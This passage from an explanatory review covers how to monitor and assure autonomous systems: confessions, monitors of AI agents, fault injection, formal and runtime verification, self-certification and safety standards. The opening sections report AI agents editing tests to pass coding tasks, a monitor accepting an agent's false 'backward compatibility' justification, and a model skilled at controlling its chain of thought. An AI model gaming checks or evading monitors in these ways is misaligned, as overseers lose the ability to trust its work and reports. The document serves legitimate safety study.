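*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises a more serious objection. If the model claims that everything is fine, checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original work. If the judge can't check it, *d* is zero and the model earns the same reward for a denial as for the truth. Confessions are therefore likely to work best for misbehaviour a judge could recognise after a hint, such as an edited test file. They may help much less with a subtle error in a long proof.

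### Checking the result instead of the report

An external check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code tailored to a particular test.

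A second language model can also read the record of the work to detect cheating. Monitors based on two Claude models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems. On the larger tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. One agent had to make a database program stop using outdated option names, but an altered test required the program to prefer an old name. The agent followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the task.

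Reading a model's chain of thought gives a monitor more evidence only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its chain of thought, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

*The Six Sigma Agent* uses redundancy: several agents do the same step, and the system looks for agreement. If five agents each make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But five copies of the same model with the same broken search tool may well invent similar prices, in which case the extra copies add little protection, as with Ariane 5's two identical units.

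Some checks need no language model. For the plant's daily summary, a short program could compare every reading with the database's record of what it sent. The program would catch a made-up figure for gauge 7 or a reading copied from gauge 6, whatever the agent wrote about them. It couldn't check the agent's explanation of why a reading had changed, because the database holds no explanation to compare it with.

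## How can anyone show that the self-monitoring works?

A monitor can catch nearly every failure and still raise mostly false alarms, because real failures are rare. Their rarity also makes monitors slow to test in ordinary operation. Engineers therefore cause failures on purpose, prove properties of the software in a mathematical model, and check whether the model still matches the system while it runs.

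### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the inspection robot's localisation module fails once in 10,000 hours. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours when the module is healthy. Over a million hours, these rates would give the following results.

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Module fails | 100 | 99 |
| Module is healthy | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

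Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms are real, or 9 per cent. Statisticians call this the **base-rate problem**. If *p* is the chance of a failure in any hour, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching every failure would raise this share only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise it to about 50 per cent.

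If 50 such robots each work 20 hours a day, the control room receives about one false alarm a day and a real one every ten days. If operators dismiss half of all alarms without looking, they will respond to fewer than half of the failures, even though the monitor detects 99 per cent of them.

An automatic shutdown keeps responding to alarms however many are false, so it acts on every false one. Here it would stop the robot unnecessarily about ten times for every useful stop. That is worthwhile only if an undetected failure does more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, which is probably true in a plant corridor but much less certain on a motorway.

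Showing that a monitor catches 99 per cent of failures also takes a long time. One robot would have to run for 114 years to produce 100 failures, and catching all 100 would still be weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 98 per cent would do the same about 13 per cent of the time. Engineers would need 299 failures without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor catches at least 99 per cent. Fisher and colleagues note that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft in constant flight would need 114 years to log a billion hours.

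### Causing faults on purpose

**Fault injection** produces failures much faster. Testers deliberately cause a fault, such as a disconnected sensor or a changed bit in memory, and record whether the monitor detects the failure that follows.

The results of fault injection depend on which faults the testers choose. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends going through a design with guidewords that prompt engineers to think of deviations. For a perception module, "more" might mean reporting two objects when there is only one. The guidance suggests extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible", which covers wrong information that looks right. Testers can turn each deviation into a fault to inject.

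Testers can also flip bits at random, as radiation or a defective chip might. SASWG (2022), a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club that writes guidance on autonomous systems, notes that in some image-recognition networks a random flip is likely to produce one of only a few answers. A system could repeat every classification that gives one of those answers, which should correct the error if the flip was temporary.

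When testers inject faults, **detection coverage** is the share of the resulting failures that the monitor detects. Suppose they inject 1,000 faults into the localisation module. In 400 cases the position stays correct because the module doesn't use the faulty memory during the test. In the other 600 the position is wrong, and the monitor detects 570 of these failures, so its coverage is 95 per cent. Counting the 400 harmless faults as successes would inflate the figure to 97 per cent.

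Even a correctly calculated figure applies only to the mixture of faults used in the test. Testers can create a dead sensor by unplugging a cable, but creating a slow drift takes more work, so a test may contain a higher proportion of dead sensors than occurs in real use.

| Failure | Caught by the monitor | Share in the test | Share in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stops | 100% | 90% | 40% |
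| Position drifts slowly | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall coverage** | | **95%** | **70%** |

An alarm should also count only if it comes early enough to save the run. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor detected 88 per cent of a robot policy's failures, but it would score much lower by this standard because its alarms usually came too late.

High coverage is weak evidence that a monitor will detect faults nobody foresaw, because engineers often design the monitor from the same list of faults they use to test it. NASA's Remote Agent had 100 per cent coverage of the failures engineers chose to simulate, but the timing bug that halted it wasn't among them.

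Tests are more useful when modules make their own mistakes, as they did in Antonante and colleagues' work with the Apollo driving system. Their factor graph caught 67 per cent of the faults. That is less impressive than 95 per cent, but it is probably a better guide to performance on the road, although the researchers still chose the scenarios.

Much of this testing has to happen in simulation. *TIGARS Topic Note 5* (Kinoshita, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2020) describes simulation as one of the most important ways to assure machine learning in control systems, though one with many challenges. Testers can create rare or dangerous situations cheaply, but they have to show that the simulation resembles the real world. They can reduce this problem by connecting real components to the simulation, such as a camera that supplies images with real noise.

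### Testing the limits of the operating conditions

A car that drives from a motorway onto a minor road may have left its operational design domain even though nothing in the car has failed. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to check four situations: approaching the domain's limit from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system might detect the limit too early, too late or not at all, raise a false alarm, or keep its last judgement for too long or too short a time.

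Developers often have to simplify the limit. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it uses a single limit of 12 km/h. The lower limit makes the drone less likely to fly in dangerous wind, but also makes it refuse some flights at 13 km/h that would have been within its original limits.

When several conditions interact, tests can only sample the boundary. Five conditions with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend adding simulation and analysis where the boundary is complex. Simulation and analysis don't help if the boundary is vague. For example, a farm robot that may work in rain but not snow has to decide when sleet becomes snow, and testers can't tell whether it decided correctly until somebody has defined the difference.

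### Proofs and the assumptions behind them

**Formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that a property holds in every case a model covers. In *model checking*, one form of this, a program explores every state the model can reach. This suits a decision-making module that works with a limited number of yes-or-no facts. The proof can show that the module always chooses correctly given the information it receives, but not that the information is true.

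Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher use a car's cruise control to illustrate the role of assumptions. The proof assumes that nobody brakes and accelerates at once. To see why this could matter, suppose that the module follows two rules:

1. If the driver presses the accelerator, speed up.
2. Otherwise, if the driver presses the brake, slow down.

The engineers want to prove that the car slows down whenever the driver brakes. The model checker finds no exception if they assume that the driver never presses both pedals at once. Without that assumption, it soon finds a case where the driver presses both and the car speeds up.

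Assumptions also keep the search manageable. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 16 combinations at each step, and four of them have both pedals pressed. Leaving those out reduces the number of possible sequences over ten steps from about 1.1 trillion to 62 billion.

But a real driver may rest a foot on each pedal, or a pedal sensor may stick. **Runtime verification** checks such assumptions while the car is driving. The monitor needs only one rule, "not both pedals", and if the rule is broken, the car can switch off the cruise control and alert the driver. A violation means that the proof no longer rules out dangerous behaviour, not that such behaviour is about to happen. The monitor could miss a violation if a sensor sticks in the "not pressed" position, and it could raise false alarms if it reacts whenever a driver changing pedals touches both for a few milliseconds.

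Fisher and colleagues suggest going beyond a single module by modelling an environment in which any subsystem may fail at any time, then checking whether the whole system always responds safely. Such a proof would be much stronger than one covering a few scripted failures, but it is hard to achieve. Ten subsystems that can each be working or broken have 1,024 possible combinations at every moment, and Iftikhar and Weyns had to give up checking failures at arbitrary times for their traffic cameras.

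Formal models also leave things out. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods with caution and combining them with testing, because it is difficult to show that a model adequately represents a complicated system in a complicated environment. This seems right to me as engineering practice, because even a proof that covers every case in the model can miss a case that a test could reveal.

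### Comparing the system with its certified limits

Regulators often approve a system based on a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Wagner and Carlan (2024) distinguish valid arguments, whose premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion if true, from sound ones, whose premises are also true. Suppose a safety case argues that a car can stop in time because its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the brakes wear and can no longer do this, the same argument becomes unsound because its premise is now false.

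Fisher and colleagues propose **self-certification** to detect such changes. The system checks whether it is still within the limits of its existing certificate, rather than issuing itself a new one. To do this, it compares the self model described earlier with a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from certification.

Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. In its self model, the antenna is working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. If the antenna suffers damage, the check goes as follows:

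1. A health monitor reports the damage, and the self model now lists the antenna as not working.
2. A monitor linked to the safety model concludes that the aircraft can't send, and so can't meet the requirement.
3. It reports a safety-critical communication failure to the decision-making module.
4. That module looks for another way to meet the requirement. If it finds none, it may have to make an emergency landing.

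The second step does not follow from the self model. If a working antenna can both send and receive, a broken one may have lost only the ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues recognise this, and leave the decision-making module to detect in the fourth step that the aircraft can still send. Separate entries for sending and receiving would prevent the false alarm, which shows how much a self-certifying system depends on the detail of its self model.

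The proposal describes an architecture with a worked example but no experiment, so it provides no detection rates. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents from which software would struggle to extract exact limits. They leave open whether safety cases contain enough detail to write monitors from, and whether the monitors would fit regulators' certification processes.

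### Who monitors the monitor?

A second monitor could check the first, but the second would then need checking too. The chain can end with a regular test, a person or a part simple enough to verify.

Suppose the robot's monitor stops working once in 50,000 hours without any sign. If technicians test it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the monitor is not working about 9 per cent of the time. If the robot tests it every day at the dock, by feeding it a false four-metre jump in position and waiting for the alarm, that share falls to about 0.02 per cent. But the daily test shows only that the monitor still detects that kind of jump.

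*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that current aviation safety methods assume an automated function can hand authority to a pilot. This assumption becomes harder to rely on when automation replaces one of the two pilots. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can need around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over.

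The final check in the chain has to be independent of what it checks. Suppose 2 per cent of failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of the rest. It then misses about 3 per cent in total. Making it ten times better at detecting the rest would reduce this only to about 2.1 per cent, so a separate power supply would help more than a better algorithm.

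Independence also matters for false alarms. If the robot from the start of this section had two independent monitors and stopped only when both raised an alarm, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. But if one in ten of each monitor's false alarms came from a cause that affected both, such as a reflective wall, the share would fall to about 50 per cent. SASWG warns that separately trained networks may not be diverse enough if they share much of their training data. Modules that test each other can identify the faulty ones only if enough of them are working.

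The main argument for a simple checker is that engineers can verify it more thoroughly than the module it checks. A rule that keeps a robot below 1 metre per second fits on one line, while the network that steers the robot may have millions of parameters. Fisher and colleagues make this argument for runtime monitors in general, and the Simplex architecture relies on it.

A simple checker may be unable to detect a complex error. SASWG describes a very simple check for unfamiliar inputs. It stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and accepts anything in between. Suppose a robot was trained on fast drives in bright corridors and slow drives in dark ones. A fast drive in a dark corridor would pass the check because its speed and light level are both within range, even though that combination never appeared in the training data.

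Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls. A checker could confirm that the detector's messages arrive on time and in the right format, but it couldn't recognise that a wall was missing from them without some way of detecting the wall itself. If it used another neural network for this, it would no longer be simple. Their remedy is to add a different type of sensor. A bumper or a distance sensor can't show why the detector failed, but it can stop the robot before or soon after it hits the wall.

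The argument for a simple checker is therefore strongest when the danger is easy to measure, such as excessive speed or a low battery, and weakest when the checker would have to understand the scene as well as the module does. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for arguing that a safety monitor works, and others for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument. For the office robot, one defeater might be that the checker uses the same camera as the detector.

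### What assurance guidance asks for

Three prominent documents set out what developers should demonstrate. SCSC-153 comes from SASWG, SACE from the University of York, and UL 4600 from the safety organisation UL.

The current edition of the first, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), concentrates on systems that use machine learning. It sometimes calls for what is "appropriate" or "suitable", and developers should explain and justify how they have interpreted these words. The 2022 edition set five objectives for tolerating problems and four for providing information. If a sensor fails, for example, the system might use the sensor's last good value, a fixed safe value or a value from another source, or declare its own output incorrect.

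Under SACE, developers work through the design level by level. At each level, they have to identify hazardous failures, provide a remedy for each and justify that the remedy is sufficient. If they change the design, they have to repeat the analysis, because the change may have introduced new failures.

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, requires a safety case with explicit claims and lists many points to consider, mainly for road vehicles. A developer who relies on a monitor would therefore have to claim that it works and supply the evidence. GlobalSpec reports that the standard also covers maintenance, later changes in the environment and data from vehicles in use. The second edition revised the requirements for sensors, hazard logs and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*.

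| Guidance | Fault tolerance | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SASWG, 2022 edition | Tolerate failed inputs, unfamiliar inputs, internal faults, attacks and wrong outputs | Inform people and other systems; keep secure records for maintenance and investigations |
| Hawkins and colleagues (SACE) | Find and reduce hazardous failures at every level of the design | Document the analysis and its assumptions; consider whether a person taking over has enough time and information |
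| UL (UL 4600) | Support safety claims with argument and evidence | Include data collected in the field |

These documents are more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding how good a monitor must be. According to the 2022 edition of SCSC-153, detection of unfamiliar inputs should be "suitably accurate", which may mean no missed detections, no false alarms or not too many of either. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. A developer could follow both and still have to decide whether a monitor is acceptable when 9 per cent of its alarms are real.

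Evidence that following the guidance makes systems safer is also limited. The 2022 edition of SCSC-153 said that its objectives were not yet "proven through use", although several projects had applied them, and that their justification was stronger in theory than in practice. SASWG has compared the objectives with other guidance, a comparison that can reveal omissions but can't show that the objectives prevent accidents.

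Records from systems in service could provide better evidence, but they also have gaps. SASWG notes that a vehicle may not detect that it has been in an accident if only something else was damaged, and that a near miss may cause no damage. If a vehicle saves data only when its own monitors raise an alarm, the records will leave out the failures those monitors missed.
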